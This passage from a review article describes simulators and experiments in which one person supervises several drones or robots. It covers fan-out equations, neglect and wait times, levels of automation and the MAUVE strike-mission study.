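# Simulators in which one operator supervises several uninhabited aircraft

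## What these simulators are and what they measure

Since about 2000, researchers in engineering psychology and robotics have built computer simulators in which one person directs several uninhabited aircraft (drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles) at once. The simulated aircraft mostly fly themselves. The participant sits at a desk, gives them destinations and responds to events, while the program logs every click. Some versions add boats, underwater vehicles or ground robots, since the operator's difficulty is much the same. Each machine needs attention now and then, and sometimes several need it at once. Researchers call a simulator a testbed when they can set its task, automation and events before each session.

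A typical session might begin with four aircraft on a map, each on a route that a planner computed before take-off. A few minutes later, a striped circle marking a new air-defence site appears across the second aircraft's route. The operator drags a turning point on the map so that the route bends around the site. Meanwhile, the fourth aircraft has photographed a suspected target, and the operator has to decide whether the vehicles in the picture are enemy tanks. A simulated commander sends a message asking when the first aircraft will arrive. Then a warning light indicates engine trouble in the third. The operator never touches a control stick, and for most of the session at least three of the four aircraft fly unattended.

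In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes, while automation does the continuous control. The standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. In his scheme, the person deals only with a computer, which works the motors and reads the sensors. The person has five jobs: planning, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. Dragging the turning point was an intervention with a little planning. Noticing the circle was monitoring, which doesn't show up in a log of clicks, and this is a problem for several of the measures below.

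The number of aircraft one person can supervise depends heavily on which decisions are automated. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a model with three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and avoiding threats. The outermost loop covers decisions about the mission and the camera. Monitoring the vehicle's health spans all three. An operator who has to work in the innermost loop has little attention left for anything else, so having one person supervise several aircraft assumes that the automation flies them and does most of the navigating.

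### Why simulate, and why reverse the ratio

*Teams*, part of an online survey of research on people and robots, gives at least two people as the typical crew of a single uninhabited aircraft: a pilot for navigation and control, and a second operator for cameras and other sensors. In *Executive Decision Support*, Ding, Powers and colleagues set out to reverse this ratio so that one pilot coordinates a group of aircraft. Porat and colleagues list the attractions for managers: fewer operators, less training, less varied training and lower costs. They trace much of the later research to a roadmap for 2005 to 2030 in which the Pentagon asked under what conditions one pilot might control several aircraft at once.

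The usual measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at the same time. *Teams* treats it as an upper bound that holds for vehicles that are alike and independent of each other. The survey also reports that some researchers think the right question is instead how many people it takes to manage a given number of robots well, with robots passing from one person to another as needed. Most of the early testbeds nevertheless have a single operator station.

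Researchers use simulators partly because a real fleet is expensive to fly and more expensive to crash. Simulators also give them more control, since a script can easily disable the same engine at the same minute for each of two dozen participants, which no one would do with real aircraft. Simulators can also imitate automation that does not exist yet. Draper and van Breda (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO report on the supervision of uninhabited vehicles, argue that guidelines for designers have most effect before armed forces buy highly autonomous vehicles on a large scale. The NATO group arranged 15 demonstrations in eight countries, many of them with real vehicles, but a laboratory that wants to compare several versions of an unbuilt planner has to simulate the planner.

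Simulators also save time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, ran their MIT testbed MAUVE several times faster than real time, so a strike mission of several hours took 30 minutes. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, put the RESCHU testbed on the internet with a tutorial and a practice session to collect a lot of data quickly.

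The drawback of these simulators is limited realism. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) tested Air Force cadets for eight minutes at a time in a quiet room, using an Air Force testbed called MIIIRO, and themselves asked whether cadets can stand in for future supervisors. A deeper problem is that when researchers built most of these testbeds, they had no working station with one operator and many aircraft for comparison, so nobody could check how closely the simulated job resembled the real one.

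### The parts of a testbed and what the researcher varies

Nearly every display centres on a map that shows the vehicles, their routes, their targets and the areas to avoid. The operator can usually change a route on the map with the mouse. A view of time or status sits beside or below the map. MAUVE's graphical timeline runs 15 minutes ahead and marks when each aircraft should arrive, arm and fire, so the operator can see when two busy periods are about to overlap. A separate window shows messages from the aircraft about their health.

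The camera task asks the operator to make a judgment that the automation supposedly cannot. In MIIIRO, still pictures collect in a queue on a second monitor, and the operator picks out the enemy tanks. RESCHU simulates live video, and the operator pans and zooms over a town or coastline to find and mark a particular object, such as a swimming pool or a helipad. This takes far more time than clicking on a route, and the operator gives the rest of the fleet very little attention while doing it.

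Most testbeds also have a message window. In MAUVE, a simulated superior officer periodically asks questions in a chat box. Answering them is a secondary task, and neglecting it suggests that the main task has used up the operator's capacity. In MIIIRO, a light turns from green to yellow, and the operator then has ten seconds to click on it and copy a string of numbers. Such tasks indicate spare capacity only if operators treat them as secondary, and someone who finds the yellow light easier than the tank task may respond to it first.

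The researcher changes one or two features of the simulation and holds the rest constant. Nelson and colleagues varied the number of vehicles, having every cadet supervise three aircraft in one trial and five in another. Nehme varied the mix, comparing five identical aircraft with teams of five that included underwater vehicles and a high-altitude scout. A later version, RESCHU SP, adds surface vessels, several simultaneous enemies and something to protect, according to Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The effect of the mix is hard to isolate because underwater vehicles are slow and need the operator less often, so a more varied team also needs less attention. Event rate can be set independently. MAUVE's easy session has seven events that force a change of plan, and its hard session has 13.

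The level of automation is how much of a decision or action the machine takes over from the person. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978, from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. These experiments frequently use two neighbouring steps near the middle. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts after a set time unless the operator vetoes the action. In MAUVE's most automated setting, the operator has 30 seconds to stop an aircraft from arming or firing.

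The level of automation can differ from task to task. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) introduced a testbed with separate levels for assigning targets, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a newer testbed, STAR-SKY, for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines as the work goes on. Researchers can also vary reliability, or how often the automation gets things right. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports ALOA experiments that varied both the route planner's reliability and its level of automation.

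### The measures and their weak points

A mission score comes closest to what a commander cares about. Nehme divided the number of targets an operator identified correctly by the number possible in that scenario, so a team of fast vehicles doesn't score higher merely by reaching more targets. But very different failings can lower the score by the same amount. An operator who overlooks an aircraft for four minutes may lose as many points as one who attends to it at once but marks the wrong building. The score also counts the automation's work as the operator's. Researchers must decide what counts as performance, too. MIIIRO logged more than 70 measures, of which Nelson and colleagues analysed four. With that many measures, some would differ between conditions by chance, so it matters whether researchers choose which to analyse before seeing the data.

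Response time is the interval between an event and the operator's action, so measuring it requires a clear starting moment and a response. In some ALOA sessions, a red aircraft symbol appeared on the map and vanished if the operator did not click on it within ten seconds. The average response time excluded missed symbols, so an operator who caught only the easy ones could look quick. Response times therefore mean little without a count of misses.

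Wait time is how long a vehicle that needs the operator goes without effective help. It is easy to log once the researcher has decided when help became necessary, but the cause of the delay is harder to determine, because an operator who hasn't responded to a problem may have missed it or may be thinking about it.

Utilisation is the share of a session in which the operator is actively engaged in a task, but definitions of engagement differ. Cummings and Mitchell count perceiving and thinking as well as acting, while Nehme, working from what the operator did on the display, leaves out all time spent monitoring. By Nehme's definition, a person who watches four aircraft intently for ten minutes and touches nothing has a utilisation of zero. These differences make it risky to compare utilisation across laboratories, and even a well-defined figure combines kinds of work that may tire people very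 differently.

Researchers measure workload, the mental demand on the operator, mostly by asking operators to rate it. The most common instrument is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from 1988 with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of their performance. Nelson and colleagues used a modified version of the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate an aircraft's handling. People usually give these ratings after the session, so one score covers both brief busy periods and long quiet ones. Participants also know how many aircraft they are supervising, and may rate five as harder than three partly because they expect it to be.

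Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. One way to measure it is to freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask the operator where each aircraft is and what it will do. The researcher can mark the answers right or wrong, but the freeze interrupts the awareness being measured and may teach operators what to memorise. Asking questions without a freeze gives operators another task during the session. The easiest method is to have operators rate their own awareness afterwards, as the cadets did, but these ratings are hard to defend as more than a measure of confidence, because an operator who never noticed an event has no reason to give a lower rating for missing it.

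Eye tracking records where the operator looks, when and for how long, and so gives the most direct evidence of which vehicle or task has the operator's attention. It supplies some of what mouse logs miss. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements which aircraft an operator was dealing with, but not when the operator had understood the new problem, and they suggested that a physiological measure might help. Eye tracking cannot show this for certain either, because people can look straight at a warning without taking it in.

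### Four ways for things to go wrong

Failure injection means deliberately causing a vehicle, alarm or decision aid to fail during an experiment. The engine warning in the session above shows why these three kinds of failure need separating. If the engine really is losing power, the vehicle has failed, and the operator has to notice, bring it home and find another aircraft for its targets. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish sudden failures, such as losing an engine or a sensor, from gradual ones, such as a slowly degrading navigation system. A gradual failure has no clear starting moment, so any response time for it depends on when the researcher decides the failure began.

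An alarm can sound when the engine is fine, or stay silent when there is a fault, leaving the operator to find it in the instrument readings. A false alarm leads only to a needless check, whereas a missed fault can lead to the loss of the aircraft. Describing an experiment's alarms only as "90 per cent reliable" therefore omits how much of the other 10 per cent was false alarms and how much was missed faults.

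A decision aid can fail even when every vehicle and alarm works. The planner might propose a route through a defended area, or the image software might recommend the wrong answer. In MIIIRO, checking for bad suggestions is part of the ordinary task, and operators should accept a suggested route unless it passes through a threat area or crosses another aircraft's path. An operator who approves everything will look fast and efficient until a bad suggestion arrives, so what such an experiment can detect depends largely on how many bad suggestions it includes and when they occur.

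An unforeseen change in the surroundings can make a plan wrong without anything breaking. For example, a threat area may open across a route, or headquarters may add a target. MAUVE and RESCHU rely mainly on events of this sort, so their results are weaker evidence about broken aircraft than the word "failure" might suggest. Nelson and colleagues included no in-flight emergencies in their trials and said a later study should add a fire or a missile hit.

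The simulators differ most in how many vehicles they give to one person and in what their builders hoped to find out.

| Simulator | Built by or for | Years | Vehicles per operator | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze robots | Brigham Young University | 2004 | Varied | Can a formula predict fan-out? |
| MAUVE | MIT | 2005–2008 | 4 | How does waiting for the operator limit capacity? |
| RESCU | MIT | 2007 | 2 to 8 | How do operators divide their attention? |
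| RESCHU | MIT | 2009 | 5 | What changes when the vehicles differ? |
| MIIIRO | US Air Force Research Laboratory | 2003–2004 | 2 to 5 | How do vehicle numbers and automation affect the operator? |
| ALOA | OR Concepts Applied | 2005–2013 | 1 or 3 | Which tasks should the machine take over, and how far? |
| RoboFlag | Cornell University | 2003–2005 | Up to 8 | Does it help to command by ready-made "plays"? |
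| Illinois simulator | University of Illinois | From 2003 | 1 or 2 | What do unreliable alarms do to the detection of failures? |
| OPS-USERS | MIT | About 2010 | Usually 4 | How should a person work with an automated planner? |
| Simulated control room | Synergy Integration, Israel | Published 2016 | From 5 when only monitoring | When does a team do better than one operator? |
| Swarm exercise and simulation | Several groups | 2020s | About 100 in the field exercise | Can a person command a group as a group? |

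## Maze-searching robots at Brigham Young University and the fan-out equation

The best-known formula for fan-out comes from Brigham Young University in Utah, where computer scientists wanted to know whether a change to a robot's controls had saved the operator effort. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich started with a single robot whose operator has turned away from it. Their imaginary robot crosses a field of trees and rocks, driving in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle. Averaged over many journeys, its speed towards the goal falls the longer the operator ignores it. The neglect time is how long this average speed takes to drop below the lowest speed the researcher will accept. Packing the trees more densely shortens the neglect time, but enlarging the field at the same density does not change it.

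A robot can have a long neglect time without being useful. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that works alone for a long time after receiving orders in formal logic, but whose operator takes even longer to write them. They therefore compare neglect time with interaction time, the time an operator needs to understand one robot's situation, decide and give a command.

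### Two forms of the equation

Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of interaction and can then run for 30 seconds unattended. It occupies the operator for 10 seconds in every 40, or a quarter of the time, so four such robots would keep the operator fully busy. In general, one robot's share of the operator's time is interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time). Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

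fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot.

A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time because they had trouble measuring it. They had put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long each ran before it stopped. The resulting times were much too long. Videotapes showed people steering robots away from dead ends well before the robots reached them, and setting short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. The researchers also had no good measure of how often people were watching a robot that was already moving. They switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, whether or not anyone is watching. The equation became:

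fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two forms differ in how they treat overlap, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Olsen and Wood illustrate this with a car and a factory robot. A car is nearly always moving while the driver steers, so its overlap is 1, and its neglect time is close to zero. Activity time therefore equals interaction time and fan-out is 1, meaning a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands idle during set-up, so its overlap is 0, but it may run for months after a day of set-up.

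Dividing the overlap formula by interaction time gives fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + overlap. This is the 2003 equation when overlap is 1, and it loses the "plus one" when overlap is 0. If a factory robot takes one day to set up and runs for 60, the 2003 equation gives 61 robots and the 2004 equation gives 60. Both are right, because one technician could look after 61 robots, with 60 working on any given day while the technician set up the other. One extra robot hardly matters at 60, but it matters a great deal when fan-out is between one and three, as it often is in the experiments below.

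### What fills the interaction time

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into at least four parts:

1. Monitoring and selection: the operator reviews all the robots and decides which one needs attention next.
2. Context switching: the operator recovers that robot's goal and its current problem.
3. Problem solving: the operator works out what the robot should do.
4. Command expression: the operator uses the mouse or keyboard to tell it.

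Ordinary desktop software involves mainly the last two. The first two should take longer as the team grows, so interaction time can't be a fixed property of the interface. As robots become more capable, fan-out should therefore rise more slowly than the equation suggests. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the main limit on fan-out, however good the robots are.

Software could select the next robot for the operator, either by presenting the robots in rotation, as a security guard's screen cycles through the cameras, or by putting the neediest robot first. Olsen and Goodrich objected to ranking by need because a robot with a broken wheel makes no progress and would keep returning to the top of the list when the operator ought to abandon it. Advising operators on which robot to select may not help much either. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for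 Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which guiding operators towards a demonstrably better selection strategy had failed to improve their performance.

### Measuring fan-out in a maze

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to add robots until they stop helping. Performance rises with each extra robot until the operator has no attention left, then levels off at what Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. It may fall if the extra robots still need attention. Finding the plateau takes many long trials. If it might lie anywhere from four to twelve robots, the researcher has to test every team size in that range with many people, and a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

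As a shortcut, Olsen and Wood gave each operator far more robots than anyone could use and counted, at regular intervals, how many were moving. They took the average count as the fan-out. They acknowledged that the surplus robots might burden the operator, but expected this to matter little when comparing interfaces.

The task was to touch every target in a randomly generated maze. The operator directed each robot by dragging a small square on the screen that marked its goal. Three types of robot used this interface. The "simple" robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could get closer to the goal, so it got stuck in dead ends. The "plan" robot detected everything within a fixed radius and computed the shortest path to the reachable point nearest its goal, which kept it out of all but the larger dead ends.

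Early trials ran into task saturation, which occurs when the task cannot use as many robots as the operator could control. With two targets on the map, for example, a third robot has nothing to do. At first all the robots started in the upper left corner and crowded together at the edge of the unexplored area. People kept driving the leading robots and left the rest behind. Olsen and Wood spread the robots around the edge of the maze instead, though they admitted that this was less realistic for a search. They also hid every area that no robot had visited. In a fully visible maze, operators only had to route robots to known targets, and the task saturated much sooner.

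Some saturation remained. In 18 runs with plan robots, the number of moving robots climbed slowly as people started them and then fell as they found the targets, so a fan-out averaged over the whole run understates how many robots people managed at the busiest point.

The first participants were also a problem, because they were students paid to attend and several didn't try to work quickly. Videotapes showed that they could easily have kept more robots going. Olsen and Wood then held races, with eight people in a room at identical workstations and cash prizes for the first three places. Fan-out rose and became more uniform. The published figures thus come from people working as fast as they could for a few minutes to win money, and an operator on a long shift may keep far fewer robots moving.

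### The results

The first competition had 18 robots and ten targets in mazes with 35 per cent obstacles. Each of the eight people ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types, for a total of 64 runs. A second competition used mazes with 22 per cent obstacles.

| Robot | Obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
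| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column shows interaction effort, which is activity time / fan-out. Olsen and Wood calculated it by rearranging the equation because most of the interaction time passes in the operator's head, where nobody can time it. They chose the name to avoid claiming that they had measured a time. For the plan robots in the denser mazes, an average of 5.11 robots were moving at any moment and each command produced 14.42 units of activity (presumably seconds). Dividing gives 14.42 / 5.11 = 2.82, but the printed value is 2.88, probably because Olsen and Wood averaged the ratio over separate runs.

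The researchers tested the equation by checking whether interaction effort stayed constant across the three types of robot. All three had the same interface, so interaction effort should be the same for each if it depends on the interface. In the first competition, fan-out more than tripled from the simple robots to the plan robots, while interaction effort stayed close to 3. Neither competition showed a statistically significant difference in interaction effort between the types.

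A third competition repeated the first on a display with a quarter as many pixels, so people had to scroll around the maze. As expected with a worse interface, effort rose, by 46 per cent for simple robots, 25 per cent for bounce robots and 26 per cent for plan robots. But this time the simple robots differed significantly from the other two, and their fan-out was only 1.12. Olsen and Wood saw that people with simple robots spent nearly all their time giving commands to a single robot and did little planning.

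The fourth competition varied the robots' speed, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner and so has a shorter neglect time. As the speed of the bounce robots rose from 3 to 15, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort declined from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed this decline in effort to less monitoring and context switching when fewer robots are moving. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so on average the operator couldn't keep even one of them moving, and their effort rose to 3.67. Olsen and Wood therefore needed separate explanations for effort falling with fan-out and for effort rising when fan-out was near one, and they acknowledged that the equation leaves out part of the relationship.

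The speed test also shows why a high fan-out is a poor goal in itself. At speed 3, an average of 4.44 bounce robots were moving, and together they covered about 13 units of ground per unit of time. At speed 15, only 1.62 were moving, but they covered about 24, nearly twice as much. Olsen and Wood's results tables omit finishing times, so it is unclear whether the faster robots found the targets sooner.

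### How much the constant effort proves

The way Olsen and Wood measured the equation's parts made it almost certain to pass these tests. If an operator gives 200 commands in a 600-second run, and each produces an average of 15 seconds of activity, the robots are active for a total of 3,000 seconds, so an average of five are moving. Interaction effort is then 15 / 5 = 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands, 600 / 200. The two figures will always match, apart from rounding and averaging, because every period of activity begins with a command.

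In the races, people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robot they had. This result is informative because they might well have slowed down to plan longer routes for the plan robots. But the interval between commands includes any time the operator spends daydreaming, so an interface will appear to take twice the effort if its operator is idle half the time. This is why the unmotivated students distorted the data so much, and why interaction effort is only meaningful when the operator is working at full capacity.

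The figure is also noisy. Effort for the bounce robots rose by 22 per cent between the first two competitions, although only the mazes had changed. The much smaller display raised it by 25 per cent. With only eight people per competition, a lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the efforts were equal, and a designer would need far more data to detect a modest improvement in an interface.

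The robots never crashed or broke down, either. Olsen and Wood argued that in reality people would trust their robots less and intervene sooner, which would shorten activity time without invalidating the equation. Their argument doesn't account for losing a robot. In the maze, a robot that ran into an obstacle waited, and an operator who came late lost only a little time. An aircraft that needs help can't always stop and wait, so the harm from one late response may outweigh the benefit of the extra aircraft.

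### Neglect tolerance and mixed teams

Both forms of the equation apply to identical robots that work independently. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) tried to relax the requirement that the robots be identical, and to predict a team's performance from measurements on single robots. They returned to neglect time, but measured it with an operator present. Forty students guided a simulated robot through a maze. Whenever they left it, the software kept them busy for a set period with a second robot or two-digit sums. The researchers recorded the first robot's progress towards its goal as a fraction of the best possible progress, both while the students ignored it and after they came back.

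The study compared three kinds of control (a joystick, instructions for the next junction, and a series of waypoints), and each student used two of them. After 30 seconds without attention, robots following waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of capacity, while the others had fallen to zero or close to it. Crandall and colleagues define neglect tolerance as a pair of numbers, neglect time and interaction time, which both depend on the level of performance the researcher will accept. A lower standard permits longer neglect, so it can give the same robots a higher fan-out. This alone makes published fan-outs from different laboratories hard to compare.

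Eight experienced students repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, with the computer game Tetris as the distraction. Waypoints had been clearly superior in the simulator, but in the building the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so waypoints on the map didn't always match the right places on the floor. Junction-by-junction instructions gave better peak performance in the building, although performance with them still declined faster when the operator looked away.

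For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the single ratio with a test. A team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is at least as long as the combined interaction times of all the others. A team of three robots that each need 10 seconds of interaction and have neglect times of 60, 40 and 15 seconds fails, because serving the first two takes 20 seconds, which is longer than the third robot's neglect time. The test is stricter than necessary because it allows each robot only one visit per round. An operator who returned to the third robot after each visit to another would leave it alone for only 10 seconds at a time, and all three would stay above the threshold.

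Switching attention also takes time. In the measured curves, a robot's performance didn't improve as soon as the operator returned to it, because the operator first had to work out what was going on. A later version of the feasibility test adds this switching time, which can be long and varies with the task. Team size may affect it less than Olsen and Wood expected. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people collect objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight robots. They estimated the switching time at about 1.7 seconds for every team size. Interaction time fell slightly as the teams grew, from 18.2 to 15.7 seconds. Their interface showed each robot's status beside its button, which probably made selection easier.

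To test their predictions, Crandall and colleagues measured neglect tolerance with 13 people and then had another 24 manage teams of three robots. Some robots needed instructions at each junction, and others could explore and plan their own way to a region. The predicted finishing times were close to the actual times in simple mazes, and the predicted ranking of the teams was almost entirely correct. In complex mazes, people whose teams had two or three of the less capable robots finished considerably faster than predicted.

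Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, explain why. The model assumed that operators would serve the robots one after another, guiding each to its own goal. When overloaded, people instead spread the robots out and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, ignoring the other robots. They could do so because any robot could collect any goal, so the robots were not really independent. The equation cannot represent a change of strategy, which people are likely to make when they are overloaded.

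Goodrich and colleagues also found that a longer neglect time can make the operator slower to respond. Sixteen people did arithmetic while looking after a robot that occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, they took significantly longer to notice it had stopped when it was following waypoints than when they were steering it themselves. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. Making a robot more autonomous may therefore raise fan-out less than expected unless the interface also alerts the operator when the robot needs help.

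Crandall and Cummings tested the neglect-time equation and got a different answer for each team size. The times they measured with two robots give a fan-out of 22.26 / 18.19 + 1, or about 2.2, while those with eight robots give 4.3. Actual performance was best with between four and six robots. One reason for the discrepancy is that neglect time ended whenever the operator returned to the robot, and an operator with only two robots returns early, so the measure reflects how busy the operator is as well as how well the robot manages alone. The equation also leaves out the time that robots spend waiting for the operator, which averaged 68 seconds per cycle in the eight-robot teams. Researchers at MIT built their own model around this waiting time. The survey section *Teams* treats fan-out only as a guideline for designers.

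## MAUVE: four strike aircraft and the time they spend waiting

The MIT researchers studied waiting with MAUVE (the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), in which an aircraft that waits too long for its operator misses its target. Four identical aircraft fly a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Each target has a 10-second window for arming the weapon, then a 20-second window for firing it. An aircraft that reaches its target circles there until the operator acts, even after the window has closed.

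*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the mission. The aircraft have 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets, and the original plan brings each aircraft to each of its targets 30 seconds before the arming window opens. The plan has to change when a new target or threat area appears, headquarters moves a target from one aircraft to another, or a fault forces an aircraft to return to base. In the quiet session these replanning events come one at a time, about three minutes apart, while in the busy session two or three sometimes come within a minute.

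About every two minutes, the simulated commander asks the operator a question. Operators can answer some with a glance at the display, such as how many targets have firing windows that open in the next five minutes. Others take some working out, such as which of the first aircraft's targets the fourth could most easily take over if the first had to return to base. Operators know that these questions have the lowest priority.

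Operators could also ask to postpone a target's deadline, either because an aircraft was running late or to spread out their own work. The program granted a request made *t* seconds before the deadline with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), which is 12 per cent at one minute, 49 per cent at five minutes and 86 per cent at fifteen. Operators knew only that earlier requests were more likely to be granted. Each reply took five seconds, and they could not make another request until it arrived.

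The researchers built four versions of the scheduling display, each with more automation than the last:

- **Manual:** a table of arrival times and deadlines, with a note of the next expected action for each aircraft.
- **Passive:** the same information as four coloured timelines, one above the other, so that a late arrival shows up as a marker to the right of the firing window.
- **Active:** the timelines, plus a program that highlights periods when several aircraft will need the operator at once and suggests which deadline to move.
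- **Superactive:** the timelines without the suggestions. The computer arms and fires by itself unless the operator vetoes the action, but the operator still has to replan routes and check that each target is still a valid one.

### Three kinds of waiting

The original fan-out equation (neglect time / interaction time + 1) assumes that the operator steps in as soon as a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell identified three reasons why a vehicle might wait instead. Suppose one aircraft flies into a threat area, and the operator takes 25 seconds to plan a way out. The aircraft spends those 25 seconds waiting during interaction. If a second aircraft becomes ready to fire in the meantime, it waits in a queue. A third has been circling an expired target for two minutes and the operator hasn't noticed, so it is waiting because of lost situation awareness.

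Interaction time already includes the first kind, so Cummings and Mitchell added only the other two to the equation:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of interaction, so the original equation gives 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 vehicles. If the vehicle also waits 20 seconds for the operator in each cycle, the revised equation gives 120 / 40 + 1 = 4.

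The revised equation counts waiting as though it took up the operator's time, which it doesn't. In the example, a full cycle lasts 160 seconds, and the operator spends only 20 of them on any one vehicle. Based on working time alone, one person could serve eight vehicles, each waiting an eighth of the time. Cummings and Mitchell put waiting in the denominator because the operator should have been dealing with the vehicle during that time. The lower figure therefore includes a penalty for late service, and the right size for that penalty depends on how much harm a delay does on a particular mission. They present the result as an upper limit on capacity, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

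Some waits do no harm. An aircraft that leaves one target 20 seconds late may still reach the next on time if the plan has 30 seconds of slack. The 2007 chapter *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* extends these time-based models by relating the operator's performance to the mission's costs and complexity.

### Twelve operators and what they missed

Twelve people took part, three with each version of the display. Nine were reserve officers in training or serving officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, though none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did both the quiet session, with seven replanning events, and the busy one, with 13.

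To measure the waits, Mitchell and colleagues reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. They assumed the operator was attending to whichever aircraft was selected on screen. They counted a missed target as 30 seconds of waiting and a missed inspection of bomb damage as 45. The means below appear to be session totals averaged over all operators. The interaction shares are what remains after subtracting the other two.

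| Reason for waiting | Mean | Share, quiet session | Share, busy session | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Lost situation awareness | 263.7 s | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

Aircraft waited more often for the first two reasons, but the delay was many times longer when an operator failed to notice a problem. The waiting time caused by lost awareness also varied widely between operators, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. This time increased significantly in the busy session, but the rise in its share from 63 to 72 per cent was not statistically significant.

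As the researchers had expected, interaction waits were significantly shorter with the active and superactive versions than with the two less automated versions. But when Cummings and Mitchell put the busy session's waits into their equation, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. The smallest fall was for the superactive version, in which the operator had the fewest routine actions to perform. In the constructed example, falls of 36 and 67 per cent would correspond to about 14 and 72 seconds of waiting per cycle.

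Lost awareness correlated strongly with a poor score, but some of that correlation comes from the scoring. Operators lost points for missed targets and inspections, and the researchers also added 30 or 45 seconds of waiting for each one, so the same mistake counted in both measures. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that unnoticed problems ruin missions.

### Why the active version did badly

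Mitchell and colleagues expected the passive and active versions to produce the least waiting caused by lost awareness, because they would keep people involved without overloading them. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had already found advantages in management by consent. But in the busy session, the active version had the lowest mission scores and the most waiting caused by lost awareness, and it was significantly worse than the superactive version on both measures. In the quiet session, scores did not differ significantly between the four versions.

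Requests to move deadlines caused the trouble. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports an average of 27 requests in the busy session with the active version, or nearly one a minute, compared with about five with the manual table. Highlighting the bottlenecks led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule. Moving one deadline changed the aircraft's arrival times at all its later targets, and a suggestion that cleared one bottleneck sometimes created another. Operators often kept requesting a particular delay until the last moment, when approval was very unlikely, while other aircraft waited.

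The display also made distant problems look as certain as near ones. A bottleneck predicted for the next five minutes was highly likely, but one 10 to 15 minutes away was much less likely, because the plan would probably change before then. Cummings and Mitchell found that overloaded operators treated both as equally likely. People with the manual table couldn't easily see far-off clashes between aircraft, so they dealt with the most immediate problems. Their scores in the busy session were about average.

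Mitchell and colleagues saw a related problem with both the passive and active versions. Many operators watched the timeline so closely that they rarely looked at the map. They got their aircraft to the targets on time but often flew them through threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed an open window, but the aircraft was circling a different target. This part of the explanation rests on what the observer saw. Each version had three operators, so one or two who fixated on the schedule could account for much of the result.

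The superactive version had the best scores, but not on every measure. Operators destroyed eight targets that headquarters had withdrawn, seven of them in the busy session, and most of these errors came with the manual and superactive versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the superactive operators trusted the computer to fire and didn't check its targets against the latest orders. That may be right, but it wouldn't explain why the manual operators, who had to press the fire button themselves, also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. Eight errors are too few to establish a difference between the four versions.

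### How far to trust the capacity figures

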